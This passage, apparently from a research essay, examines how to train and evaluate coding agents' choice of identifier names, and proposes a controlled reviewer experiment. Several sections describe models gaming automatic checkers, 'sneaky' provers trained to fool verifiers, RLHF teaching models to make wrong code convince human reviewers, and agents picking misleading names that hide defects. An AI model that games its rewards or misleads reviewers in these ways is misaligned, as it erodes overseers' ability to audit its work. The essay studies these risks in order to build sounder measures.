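| Fine-tuned | 43.1% | 50.2% | 82.0 |
| Fine-tuned, with ranking | 46.0% | 55.8% | 84.5 |

With instructions alone, the model tended to propose general names such as `data`, `value` and `list`, even when the code needed more specific ones. Fine-tuning clearly changed this. The benefit of ranking is less certain, because the test had only 200 functions and the gain was about six exact matches.

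The larger problem is that the training treated whatever name the original author had chosen as correct, including `i`, `j` and project-specific names such as `hwOps`. A model trained this way learns to name things as insiders do. If a project had used `ledger_anchor`, the training would have rewarded the model for reproducing it. The researchers acknowledge that some of the original names are poor. They could have kept only names that people unfamiliar with the project had understood, but someone would first have to collect data on which names those were.

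### Scores from a style checker

An automatic checker can score millions of programs with little computation. Ouyang and colleagues tested Pylint, which inspects Python code without running it and gives it up to 10 points, with deductions for errors, suspicious code and breaches of convention. They divided the score by ten to get a reward between 0 and 1, then compared this with four other rewards, based on tests, similarity to a reference solution, whether the code could be parsed, and whether the answer contained any code. They trained four models, each with seven or eight billion parameters, on 1,438 hard programming problems.

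The Pylint reward sometimes improved correctness more than the test reward did. It raised the share of HumanEval benchmark problems that the model Dream-Coder solved from 70.1% to 73.8%, while the test reward lowered it to 68.3%. Qwen2.5-Coder started at 88.4%, and its score fell to 85.4% after training on Pylint scores but rose to 91.5% after training on tests. HumanEval has only 164 problems, so most of these changes amount to five or six problems each. The researchers measured only whether the code worked, and they note that their results could look different if they had measured readability.

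The models could not have learned much about what names mean from Pylint scores. Silva and colleagues point out that tools like Pylint usually check whether names follow a language's conventions, but not whether they describe what the code does. `order_total`, `ledger_anchor` and `amount_paid` all follow Python's conventions, so replacing one with another would not change the Pylint reward either.

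A team could write a stricter checker that flags any term missing from the project's glossary. It would flag `ledger_anchor` but not `amount_paid`, and an agent could satisfy it by adding "ledger anchor" to the glossary. Kadam found that models commonly exploit automatic scores in similar ways. In the studies Kadam reviewed, some fixes satisfied a checker but not human reviewers, and some models trained by reinforcement learning ended up writing trivial code. In Kadam's own tests, an AI judge gave lower ratings to code that models had revised to satisfy a checker, whichever model had written it.

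### Steering a model as it writes

Gao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Towards the Readability of LLM-Generated Codes through Multitask Representation Engineering*, changed the model's internal state instead of its training. A model represents the text it is processing as long lists of numbers. The researchers gave three models pairs of functions that differed only in their names, such as `r_w` and `reverse_words`, and subtracted one representation from the other. From many such differences they extracted a common direction, which they added back while the model worked:

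new representation = old representation + c × naming direction

A larger c pushes the model harder towards good names, and users can change c without retraining. Gao and colleagues also found directions for comments and for simpler control flow. They kept the three directions at right angles so that strengthening one would interfere less with the others.

As c increased, the models more often answered correctly when asked whether code had good names. They also became relatively more likely to produce the readable version of a function than the unreadable one. At the settings the researchers recommend, correctness fell by less than 1%. The researchers measured correctness by asking the models which of four programs was right, not by running programs the models had written. Nobody read the steered code to see whether it was easier to understand.

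The pairs also contrast only opaque names with descriptive ones, such as `r_w` with `reverse_words`. By that standard, an invented term like `ledger_anchor` might look like a good name, because it is also made of full words. To steer a model away from invented terms, researchers would need pairs that contrast them with established ones. Pairs that contrast `amount_paid` with `order_total` would have to include the surrounding code, because neither name is false on its own.

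### Asking a judge

People can recognise more in a name than a style checker can, so developers could ask people which of two programs has better names. Asking people is slow, so companies usually train a reward model to predict their choices and use its predictions as the reward. *Themis* (2026) describes reward models that score code on several criteria. For readability and maintainability, it uses code changes whose descriptions contain phrases about descriptive, consistent or appropriate naming, along with many phrases about structure.

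A judge of this kind could learn that developers prefer `order_total` to `b`. It would learn less about whether `ledger_anchor` is clear if the developers who approved it already knew what it meant. Kadam also cites research showing that both reward models and AI judges tend to favour longer answers. A naming reward with that bias would favour long names whether or not they were more informative. There appears to be no well-documented experiment that trained a coding model with a readability judge and then measured the result independently.

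### Rewarding a reader's success

Developers could also have a person or another model read an agent's code and predict what it does or decide whether it is correct. They would then reward the agent based on how well the reader performs, not on whether the reader likes the code.

The idea comes from prover-verifier games, which Anil and colleagues proposed in 2021. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, applied them to language models solving grade-school maths problems. A large model, the prover, writes a solution, and a much smaller one, the verifier, estimates whether the answer is correct. Training proceeds in rounds:

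1. The researchers train the verifier to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, using examples from the prover's earlier rounds.
2. They tell the prover to be either "helpful", which means writing a correct solution that the verifier accepts, or "sneaky", which means writing an incorrect one that the verifier accepts.
3. They reward the prover when it succeeds in its role, then start the next round by training a new verifier on the sneaky solutions as well.

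In the version that worked best, a solution received a reward of −1 if its verifier score was below average. If its score was above average, the reward was the difference between the score and the average, counted as positive if the solution's correctness matched the prover's role and negative if it didn't.

To test whether this helped people, the researchers gave human contractors 45 seconds to judge each solution. Training a model only to get the right answer had made its solutions long and eventually almost unintelligible, and the contractors judged them more slowly and less accurately. With the game, the contractors became faster and more accurate from round to round. By the end, they judged the helpful prover's solutions about as well as the original model's, although the prover solved many more problems.

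It still solved fewer problems than the model trained only for correctness. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss a legibility tax. In *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, Kim and Lee (2026) put the two models' accuracy at 60% and 80%. To avoid this loss, they trained one model to solve problems, then trained a second, the translator, to rewrite its solutions in a form that is easy to check. The translator kept the original answer 99.8% of the time. Accuracy was 56.9% after translation, almost the same as the solver's 57.0%, while their version of the ordinary prover-verifier game reached 22.3%. They suggest that the ordinary game may have done badly partly because its prover could not reason before writing the solution. They did not test whether people found the translations easier to check.

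A separate renaming pass divides the work in the same way. Its advantage over Kim and Lee's translator is that a program can guarantee the code behaves the same after renaming, so better names need not make the code less correct.

The size of the verifier also matters. Kirchner and colleagues got good results with verifiers that had used between a thousandth and about a sixtieth of the prover's computing power in training. When the verifier had used only a ten-thousandth, training was unstable and the solutions were hard to follow. When it had used as much as the prover, the prover solved problems well but people found its solutions hard to check. The researchers caution that other settings might have worked better for these sizes. A very capable reader would also be less useful for teaching a model to choose names, because if it can trace every value in the code, it will answer correctly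 whether a variable is called `order_total` or `ledger_anchor`, and the reward will again be the same for both.

Later work has extended the approach to code but not to names. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024) generalises the games to longer exchanges with several provers or verifiers, and one of its examples is checking whether a program meets its specification. In *Decision-Relevant Predictions* (2026), Claude Opus 5 proposed tests to help a judge, Claude Sonnet 5, choose the better of two programs. When prompted insistently enough, Opus 5 cut its list to just under two tests on average, but the shorter lists were less useful to the judge. A separate training experiment tracked how often the judge chose correctly. The training rewarded a model for informing a reader about code, which is close to what a naming reward should do, but the information came as tests rather than names.

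### Names that please without informing

The main objection to training on people's judgements is that an agent may learn to choose names that readers like but that don't help them understand the code. In the experiment on decompiled code, participants strongly preferred the names that DIRTY had predicted but answered questions no more accurately with them. Training on such preferences would reward plausible names, including false ones like `amount_paid`.

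Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, provide the best-known evidence that training can make wrong code more convincing. They used DeepSeek-Coder 7B, a model that is now old, to solve programming puzzles. In a pilot study, they noticed that people often judged a program by trying a few simple inputs, so they rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests for each puzzle, as an easy substitute for human approval. This reward correlated with people's judgements at 0.59, almost as closely as different people's judgements did with each other (0.63).

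Ten students with Python experience then had up to ten minutes to judge each program, and could run it on inputs of their choice. Their approval rate was 14.3 percentage points higher for programs written after the model's training than for those written before, although the model had not become more accurate. On puzzles that the model got wrong both times, they accepted 29.6% of the programs from before training and 47.9% of those from after it. They spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model and wrote slightly more tests, so they were not putting in less effort.

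The trained model's wrong programs tended to pass every test the students wrote. They also had more complicated control flow and fewer helper functions, which gave the students fewer function names to rely on. But the study did not examine names, and the reward could not have favoured persuasive ones, because it came from tests and renaming would not have changed it. The study shows that a model can learn to pass the checks people usually make. If people usually judge code by its names, training on their approval would push a model towards names that win approval.

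In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll challenged the study after examining its software. In a companion experiment, models had answered questions about long stories, but the training had cut the stories so short that most questions were impossible to answer. When they supplied the full stories and used a newer model, accuracy rose during training instead of falling. They did not repeat the human study.

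Chandna and colleagues investigated the programming experiment much less thoroughly. About 30% of the puzzle descriptions exceeded the length limit and were cut off, so the model sometimes had to guess what it should do. Chandna and colleagues did not retrain the model with complete descriptions, and write that they would be somewhat surprised if such faults explained most of the effect. Wen and colleagues reply that cutting off long inputs is common in practice. The programming result therefore stands, but it comes from ten students, it is barely significant (p = 0.049), and the missing text may explain part of the effect.

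The prover-verifier experiments provide separate evidence that models can learn to persuade. Kirchner and colleagues rewarded some provers only for raising the verifier's score, not for being right. These provers learned to win high scores with mostly wrong answers from verifiers a thousandth of their size, until the fourth round of verifier training. They failed to do so after the initial round when the verifiers were ten times larger. People also became worse at judging the sneaky prover's solutions as training went on, in a pilot study with some design flaws.

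### Is prediction harder to fake?

Supporters of reader-based rewards can reply that a false name may win a reader's approval but will lead to wrong predictions. Suppose a reader sees only the faulty line of the refund check and must predict whether the shop will refund $90 to a customer who paid $80 for a $100 order. Training could reward the agent either when the reader approves the line or when the reader correctly predicts that the shop will pay.

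| Name in the faulty line | Does the line seem to follow the rule? | Likely prediction |
|---|---|---|
| `total_before_discount` | No | The shop pays (correct) |
| `order_total` | Probably not | The shop pays, if the reader takes the total before the discount |
| `ledger_anchor` | Unclear | A guess |
| `amount_paid` | Yes | The shop refuses (wrong) |

A reward for approval would favour `amount_paid`, while a reward for correct prediction would favour `total_before_discount`. The prover-verifier reward might not help here, because it depends on knowing which programs are correct. If the shop's tests use only full-price orders, the faulty check passes and is labelled correct, so the helpful prover gets the most reward for making it look convincing. Checking predictions doesn't require such a label, because a computer can find the right answer by running the code. It could check the reader's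 predictions on random orders, even though nobody had noticed that discounts were a problem.

The orders still have to include some with discounts, because a reader relying on the name `amount_paid` would make perfect predictions on full-price orders. A second model could search for inputs on which the reader predicts incorrectly, much as the sneaky prover searches for convincing mistakes.

An agent could also raise the reader's score in ways that wouldn't help people. If the two models train together, they may develop a private vocabulary in which `ledger_anchor` reliably means the order total. A fixed reader that has never trained on the agent's code would make this less likely, but the agent could still learn that reader's quirks. A model may also make good predictions from borrowed jargon, such as "seam", that a newcomer wouldn't understand.

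The agent might also put the answer in the name. A name like `order_total_ignoring_discounts_and_shipping_before_tax` would lead to excellent predictions, but a function full of such names would be exhausting to read. Developers could penalize long names, but Clark and colleagues' experiment suggests that this can itself teach a model to write in a compressed style.

Finally, the naming reward may conflict with the others. The name `log_total_mismatch` would help readers predict the behaviour of the function that never rejects an order, but it would also make a reviewer more likely to reject the change. If the agent that wrote the function is also rewarded for accepted changes, it will gain more from `validate_totals` whenever that reward outweighs the one for readers' accuracy. A separate renaming model that isn't rewarded for accepted changes would not face this conflict, but nobody appears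 to have trained one on readers' predictions.

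## How to test whether reviewers can follow an agent's names

A team that has trained a model to choose better names, or has simply asked for them, still has to find out whether reviewers understand those names. The most direct test is to have people review the code, but that takes a lot of skilled time, so most teams will start with measures that take less. The table shows how six of these measures would probably treat three bad names for the order total in the refund check.

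| Measure | `b` | `ledger_anchor` | `amount_paid` |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming and grammar rules | Flag it | Miss it | Miss it |
| AI judge | Flags it | May flag it | Flags it only if the judge traces the value |
| Comparison with names developers accepted | Flags it | Flags it | Flags it, but also flags many good names |
| Count of undefined terms | Misses it | Flags it | Misses it |
| Predicting behaviour from the name | No better than guessing | Little better than guessing | Worse than guessing |
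| Hiding the name and asking for a new one | Mismatch | Mismatch | Mismatch |

### Rules and grammar

Many naming conventions are simple enough for a program to enforce. Villmow, Campos and colleagues collected 28 published guidelines and had developers check 2,143 names from popular open-source Java projects against them (*How Well Can Masked Language Models Spot Identifiers That Violate Naming Guidelines?*). About a third (32%) broke at least one. Some guidelines concern only form, such as a limit of 20 characters or four words. Others require the name to match what the code does. For example, a function called `getUser` should return a user, not create one.

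`ledger_anchor` and `amount_paid` both pass every check of form. But `total_before_discount`, perhaps the most helpful name for this value, is one character too long.

Villmow and colleagues also trained a language model to find bad names. The model hides a name, estimates how likely that name is given the surrounding code, and compares it with the most likely name. The bigger the gap, the more suspicious the name. Ranking names this way scored 62, and a random order scored 18, on a scale where 100 means the worst names always come first.

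The method's weakness is that bad names look normal among other bad names. In code full of single-letter names, the model predicts another single letter. Local jargon could cause the same problem, since the model may rate `ledger_anchor` as quite likely in a file that already contains `ledger_gate`. Hiding all the names at once removes this influence, but it also lowered the score to 28.

A grammar check examines how the words in a name fit together. *On the Structure and Semantics of Identifier Names* (Newman, Peruma and colleagues, 2025) describes a name by its sequence of parts of speech. `GetUserToken` and `RunUserQuery`, for example, each consist of a verb followed by a noun that modifies another noun. `order_total` and `ledger_anchor` also share a pattern, so a grammar check can't distinguish them. It can find functions whose names lack a verb, and it might also flag small words that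 state a condition, like the "if" in `warn_if_error`. The function that never rejects an order would be much clearer as `log_if_totals_differ` than as `validate_totals`, though both names start with a verb.

At least older language models are unreliable at this kind of check. Larsen, Wong and Peruma (2025), in *Exploring Large Language Models for Analyzing and Improving Method Names*, had four models label the grammar of 496 function names from scientific code. The best, Gemini 2.0 Flash, matched the human labels 61% of the time. The models could also suggest better names, and all four ended up with the same name in only 16% of cases. Llama 3.3 changed 93% of the names and Gemini 35%, so the share of names a model changes may depend more on the model than on the code. Many changes just added a verb, as when `square` became `calculate_square`. Larsen and colleagues did not test whether people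 found the new names clearer.

### AI judges

A model can also give code an overall score for readability. In *Measuring how changes in code readability attributes affect code quality evaluation*, Simões and Venson (2025) tested whether such scores depend on names. They replaced the names of variables and functions in 12 Java classes with those of vegetables and spices, such as `potato` and `parsley`. Nine models scored each class from 0 to 100 before and after the change, ten times each.

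SonarQube, a widely used tool that checks code against fixed rules, detected no difference. An established readability formula barely changed for most classes, partly because it gives better scores to dictionary words such as "potato". Scores from all nine AI judges changed, but by very different amounts. Claude 3.7 Sonnet lowered its score for every class, by 20% to 78%. GPT-4o lowered no score by more than 28% and left three unchanged. Across the 1,080 evaluations of each version, the number of explanations that criticised names rose from 4 to 890.

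AI judges can detect absurd names that a rule-based tool misses. It is less certain that they would detect `ledger_anchor`, because it sounds like something an accounting program might contain. Simões and Venson used models from 2024 and early 2025 to judge code written by people, and did not compare the scores with human judgements. A judge built on the same model as the agent might also rate the agent's coined terms as natural, though the study didn't test this.

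A team can check its judge before trusting it. It could prepare the five versions from the refund example for some agent-written code and see whether the scores fall as the names get worse. If `amount_paid` scores higher than `order_total`, the higher score is going to the name most likely to hide the error. The team should also use the same judge throughout, because a 20-point drop would be small for Claude 3.7 Sonnet but large for GPT-4o.

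### Names that developers accepted

Another approach is to compare an agent's names with names that survived code review. This assumes that accepted names are good, but Lin, Nagy and colleagues give reasons to doubt that in *On The Quality of Identifiers in Test Code*. They asked 19 people with Java experience to rate names from ten open-source projects as good, acceptable or poor. Two people rated each of 237 names from handwritten tests, and a third of their ratings were "poor". In the two projects where the researchers also checked names in the main code, only 7.5% of ratings were "poor".

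The two raters gave the same rating to 45.6% of the names from handwritten tests. That is not much better than chance, since random ratings in the same overall proportions would have matched about 34% of the time. For 15% of the names, one rater chose "good" and the other "poor". One such name was `notDao`, for an object that was not of the type stored in `dao`. One rater found it informative, while the other thought readers would expect a true-or-false value.

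Lin and colleagues also point out that several names can suit the same code. A mismatch with an accepted name is therefore a reason to check the agent's name, but it isn't evidence that the name is bad.

### Three proposals for measuring understanding

Three other measures would come closer to testing what a newcomer understands. They are proposals, so a team should try them on names it already knows to be good or bad before relying on them.

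The simplest test is to count undefined terms. For each name the agent adds, a program searches the project as it stood before the change, its documentation, and reference works on the business and on programming. A term counts as undefined if it appears in none of them and the agent hasn't defined it. Most names are compounds, and many sensible ones, such as `refund_amount`, may be new to the project, so a person or a model has to set aside compounds whose meaning is clear from their parts. The team could then compare the number of undefined terms per 100 new names with the rate in human-written changes to the same project.

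The count has to start from a fixed version of the project. Once the team merges `ledger_anchor`, a count that starts from the latest version will treat the term as established. Like a glossary check, the count also misses false names made of familiar words.

The next proposal is to show readers a name without the code and ask what the code will do in a particular case. To allow for guessing, some readers see a placeholder instead of the name:

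value of a name = share of correct predictions with the name − share with a placeholder

Suppose readers have to predict whether the shop will charge for an order whose prices don't add up. If 50% are right when the function is called `f3`, 85% with `log_total_mismatch` and 10% with `validate_totals`, the two real names score +35 and −40 points relative to `f3`. An invented term would score close to zero. This measure separates names that don't help from names that mislead, which the other quick measures can't do reliably. As with a reward for correct predictions, the questions have to include cases where a false name would lead to a wrong prediction.

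The last proposal is to hide the name, show a second reader the code, and ask them to name it. Developers rarely choose identical words, so a third person should judge whether the original name and the new one would make them expect the same behaviour. A reader who sees code that sums list prices will probably write something like `order_total`, which matches neither `ledger_anchor` nor `amount_paid`. This test takes more time than the prediction test but doesn't depend on choosing revealing cases.

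Some mismatches will be the second reader's fault. Suppose the shop investigates any refund over $500 and stores that number as `fraud_review_limit`. A reader who sees only a comparison with 500 might call it `max_refund`, which is worse because the original name gives a reason that the code doesn't show. The reader also needs to see the code with the agent's other invented terms hidden, or they may copy its vocabulary.

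### Would a maintainer merge it?

Newer benchmarks for coding agents test whether a project's maintainers would accept the agent's work. These tests are closer to real review than a naming score is, and they use agent-written code.

METR's *Many SWE-bench Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) compares maintainers' decisions with the results of automatic tests. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, had four maintainers of three open-source projects review 296 agent-written pull requests without telling them who had written the code. The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software problems, and most of the pull requests had passed its tests. The agents used models released between mid-2024 and late 2025.

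The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that their projects had already merged, and accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divided each agent's acceptance rate by 68%, so an agent with a rate of 34% would score 50%. After this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the agents' changes that passed the tests. The adjustment is uncertain because a rate based on 47 changes has a margin of error of about 13 points, so a score of 50% could be anywhere from 42% to 62%.

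Maintainers gave one main reason for each rejection: the change didn't solve the problem, it broke other code, or its quality was poor. The last category covers wordy code and departures from the project's standards, and would also include bad names. According to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*, many rejections were for functional errors rather than style. Names could explain only some of the rest, and we can't tell from the study how many.

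Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, has built a benchmark around maintainers' standards. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes how maintainers of 36 open-source projects spent more than 40 hours on each task and wrote out what a change must do for them to merge it. Some criteria are blockers, and a solution that fails one scores zero. Others, usually including style and readability, only add to the score of solutions that pass every blocker. A language model grades these softer qualities.

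This limits how much names can affect the result. If naming makes up 5% of the score on every task and an agent clears the blockers on half of them, going from terrible names to perfect ones raises its average by 2.5 points. Naming can't affect the functional tests much either. Where tasks allow many solutions, a model can adapt the tests to whatever function names the agent chose. That is fair to agents that choose good but unexpected names, though it also means `ledger_gate` scores as well as `log_total_mismatch`.

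A maintainer could still make a naming rule a blocker. One existing blocker rejects code that prints warnings correctly but uses the project's new warning function only for the first line. Tests of the program's output would not detect this problem, which could cause trouble if someone later changes the function.

Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) has larger tasks and 43% more blocking criteria. Some of these criteria check whether an agent fixes every instance of a bug when the request mentions only one, which would matter if the refund error were in two files. Claude Opus 5.5 had the best score at launch, 45.5%, and Anthropic reported 49.1% for Claude Fable 5.2 in November. Neither score measures how clear the model's names were, because a model with excellent names and more bugs could get the same score.

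Merge decisions also have the weaknesses of a training reward based on approval. A false name like `validate_totals` can raise the merge rate, and maintainers can't represent newcomers because they already know their project's vocabulary. To isolate the effect of names, researchers would have to vary only the names and know in advance which changes are faulty.

### An experiment that varies only the names

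The missing experiment would start with real pull requests that coding agents submitted to several projects. Researchers would add ordinary defects to some and deceptive shortcuts to others, and leave an equal number clean. They would then make five versions of each pull request by changing only the identifier names, and run the tests to confirm that all five behave identically.

| Names | What the refund check compares with | The function that never rejects an order |
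|---|---|---|
| Descriptive | `order_total` | `log_total_mismatch` |
| Opaque | `b` | `f3` |
| Invented | `ledger_anchor` | `ledger_gate` |
| Invented, with a glossary | `ledger_anchor`, "the sum of the list prices" | `ledger_gate`, "records orders whose prices don't add up" |
| Misleading | `amount_paid` | `validate_totals` |

Titles, descriptions and comments would have to state the business rule and stay the same in every version, so they couldn't use any of the names that change.

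The choice of names could easily bias the result. Researchers who know about the defect may give it away in the descriptive names they write, so they could instead show the code to developers who don't know about it and use the names those developers choose. The invented terms should come from real agent sessions, since terms that researchers make up might be stranger than anything an agent writes. In the misleading version, only the names connected with the defect should be false, and they should fit the surrounding code, unlike the names in the obfuscation experiment.

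Reviewers should be professional developers who are new to the projects. Each would have about ten minutes per change to decide whether to approve it, describe any fault, and rate their confidence. The researchers would record how long each review took and whether the reviewer looked up the renamed items, which would show whether strange names make people check. Their analysis would include everyone who missed the defect, unlike those of the earlier experiments on how quickly people find defects. Whoever scores the answers shouldn't know which names a reviewer saw, so someone else would first have to replace the names quoted in the reviewers' comments.

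Recruiting reviewers may be the hardest part. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports that a growing number of developers declined to join METR's study of AI tools because they didn't want to work without AI. Becker and colleagues think that cutting the pay from $150 to $50 an hour also affected who took part. Developers willing to review code without AI may be unusually careful readers who are less hindered by bad names. One remedy is to let half of the reviewers use an AI assistant and analyse the two groups separately. Becker and colleagues also found that recorded times were unreliable for people who ran several agents at once, so each reviewer should handle one change at a time.

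Detection rates and false alarms have to be considered together, because a reviewer who rejects everything finds every defect. A standard way to combine them is

d′ = z(detection rate) − z(false alarm rate)

where z converts a share into a position on a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. Suppose reviewers with descriptive names catch 60% of the faulty changes and wrongly reject 20% of the clean ones, while those with invented names catch 70% and wrongly reject 50%. The first group has a d′ of about 1.1 and the second about 0.5. The invented names would have made reviewers more suspicious but worse at telling faulty code from sound code.

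### How many reviews the experiment needs

The number of reviews depends on how small a difference the researchers want to detect. If p₁ and p₂ are the detection rates under two sets of names and p̄ is their average, the number of independent reviews needed for each set is

n = [1.96 × √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% significance level, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists. Halving the difference roughly quadruples the number of reviews needed. For a fall from 60% to 50%, the top of the fraction is about 3.87 and the bottom is 0.01, so each set of names needs about 390 reviews. For a fall from 60% to 40%, the bottom is 0.04, so about 97 reviews per set are enough.

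Earlier studies were much smaller. Tufano and colleagues had 24 reviews per condition, enough to reliably detect only a fall from 60% to about 20%. The obfuscation experiment had just over 100 answers per version, enough to detect a fall of about 20 points.

Testing five sets of names with 390 reviews each takes 1,950 reviews of faulty changes, and an equal number of reviews of clean changes brings the total to 3,900. Comparing each of the other four sets with the descriptive one also creates four chances of a false result. Dividing the 5% significance level by four is a simple correction, but it raises the faulty-change reviews needed per set from 390 to about 550. The researchers could avoid this increase by choosing one main comparison in advance, such as invented against descriptive names.

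Few people will review only one change, and reviews by the same person are not independent, because a careful reader does well on all of them. Let ρ be the correlation between two reviews by one person, and m the number of faulty changes each person reviews. If everyone sees only one kind of name, the researchers need n × (1 + (m − 1)ρ) reviews per set. If everyone sees all five kinds, on different changes, the researchers can compare each person with themselves, and the requirement falls to roughly n × (1 − ρ). With ten faulty changes per person and n = 390, the totals are:

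| Correlation between one person's reviews | Reviewers needed if each sees one kind of name | Reviewers needed if each sees all five |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 371 | 176 |
| 0.3 | 722 | 137 |

Showing every reviewer all five kinds is clearly more efficient, but it may change how they read. Someone who has just discovered that `validate_totals` never rejects anything will probably distrust the next reassuring name. The researchers should therefore vary the order from person to person and check whether each person's first few reviews show the same pattern as the rest.

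Adding reviewers can't make up for having too few defects, because even a precise result from only ten defects might apply only to those ten. It would be better to prepare several dozen and show each equally often under every kind of name, without showing any reviewer the same change twice. Names may also affect how well reviewers catch ordinary defects and deceptive shortcuts differently, and estimating each effect with the same precision would take twice as many reviews.

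### Which results would support which view

Half of the changes should be short and half long, to compare the effect of names with the effect of size. Coding agents should also review the same changes. The results would provide evidence about the rival views.

| Result | View it would support |
|---|---|
| Detection is clearly lower with invented names than with descriptive ones | Invented terms make agents' code harder to audit |
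| Detection falls with invented names, but a glossary restores it | Coined terms are acceptable if agents define them |
| Reviews take longer with poor names, but detection hardly changes | Names affect speed, not how many defects people find |
| Long changes lower detection much more than poor names do | Size and structure matter more than names |
| Detection is lowest with misleading names, and confidence stays high | Plausible but false names are more dangerous than strange ones |
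| Agents find more defects than people under every set of names | Machines should do the reading |

A statistically insignificant difference would not show that names don't matter. With 390 independent reviews per set, the margin of error for the difference between two detection rates is about seven percentage points. If the rates came out equal, the experiment would rule out a fall of ten points but not one of five. Teams would have to decide beforehand how large a fall they could tolerate, and a payments company would presumably tolerate less than a games company.

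Some of the reviewers could also return each week to review further changes in the same project, where the same terms recur. If their detection rate with invented names rose to match the rate for descriptive names after a few sessions, the terms would mainly be a problem while reviewers were learning them. If it stayed lower, the terms would continue to make each review less effective.

The version with agents could come first because it is much cheaper. In the human experiment, 176 people would each review ten faulty and ten clean changes, spending ten minutes on each change. That would take almost 590 hours and cost about $88,000 at METR's original rate of $150 an hour. Yang and colleagues' best agent cost $2.97 per review, so the same 3,520 reviews would cost about $10,500. The agents' results couldn't replace people's, but they would reveal defects that are too easy or too hard to find,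 and false names that no reviewer would believe, before anyone paid for human time.
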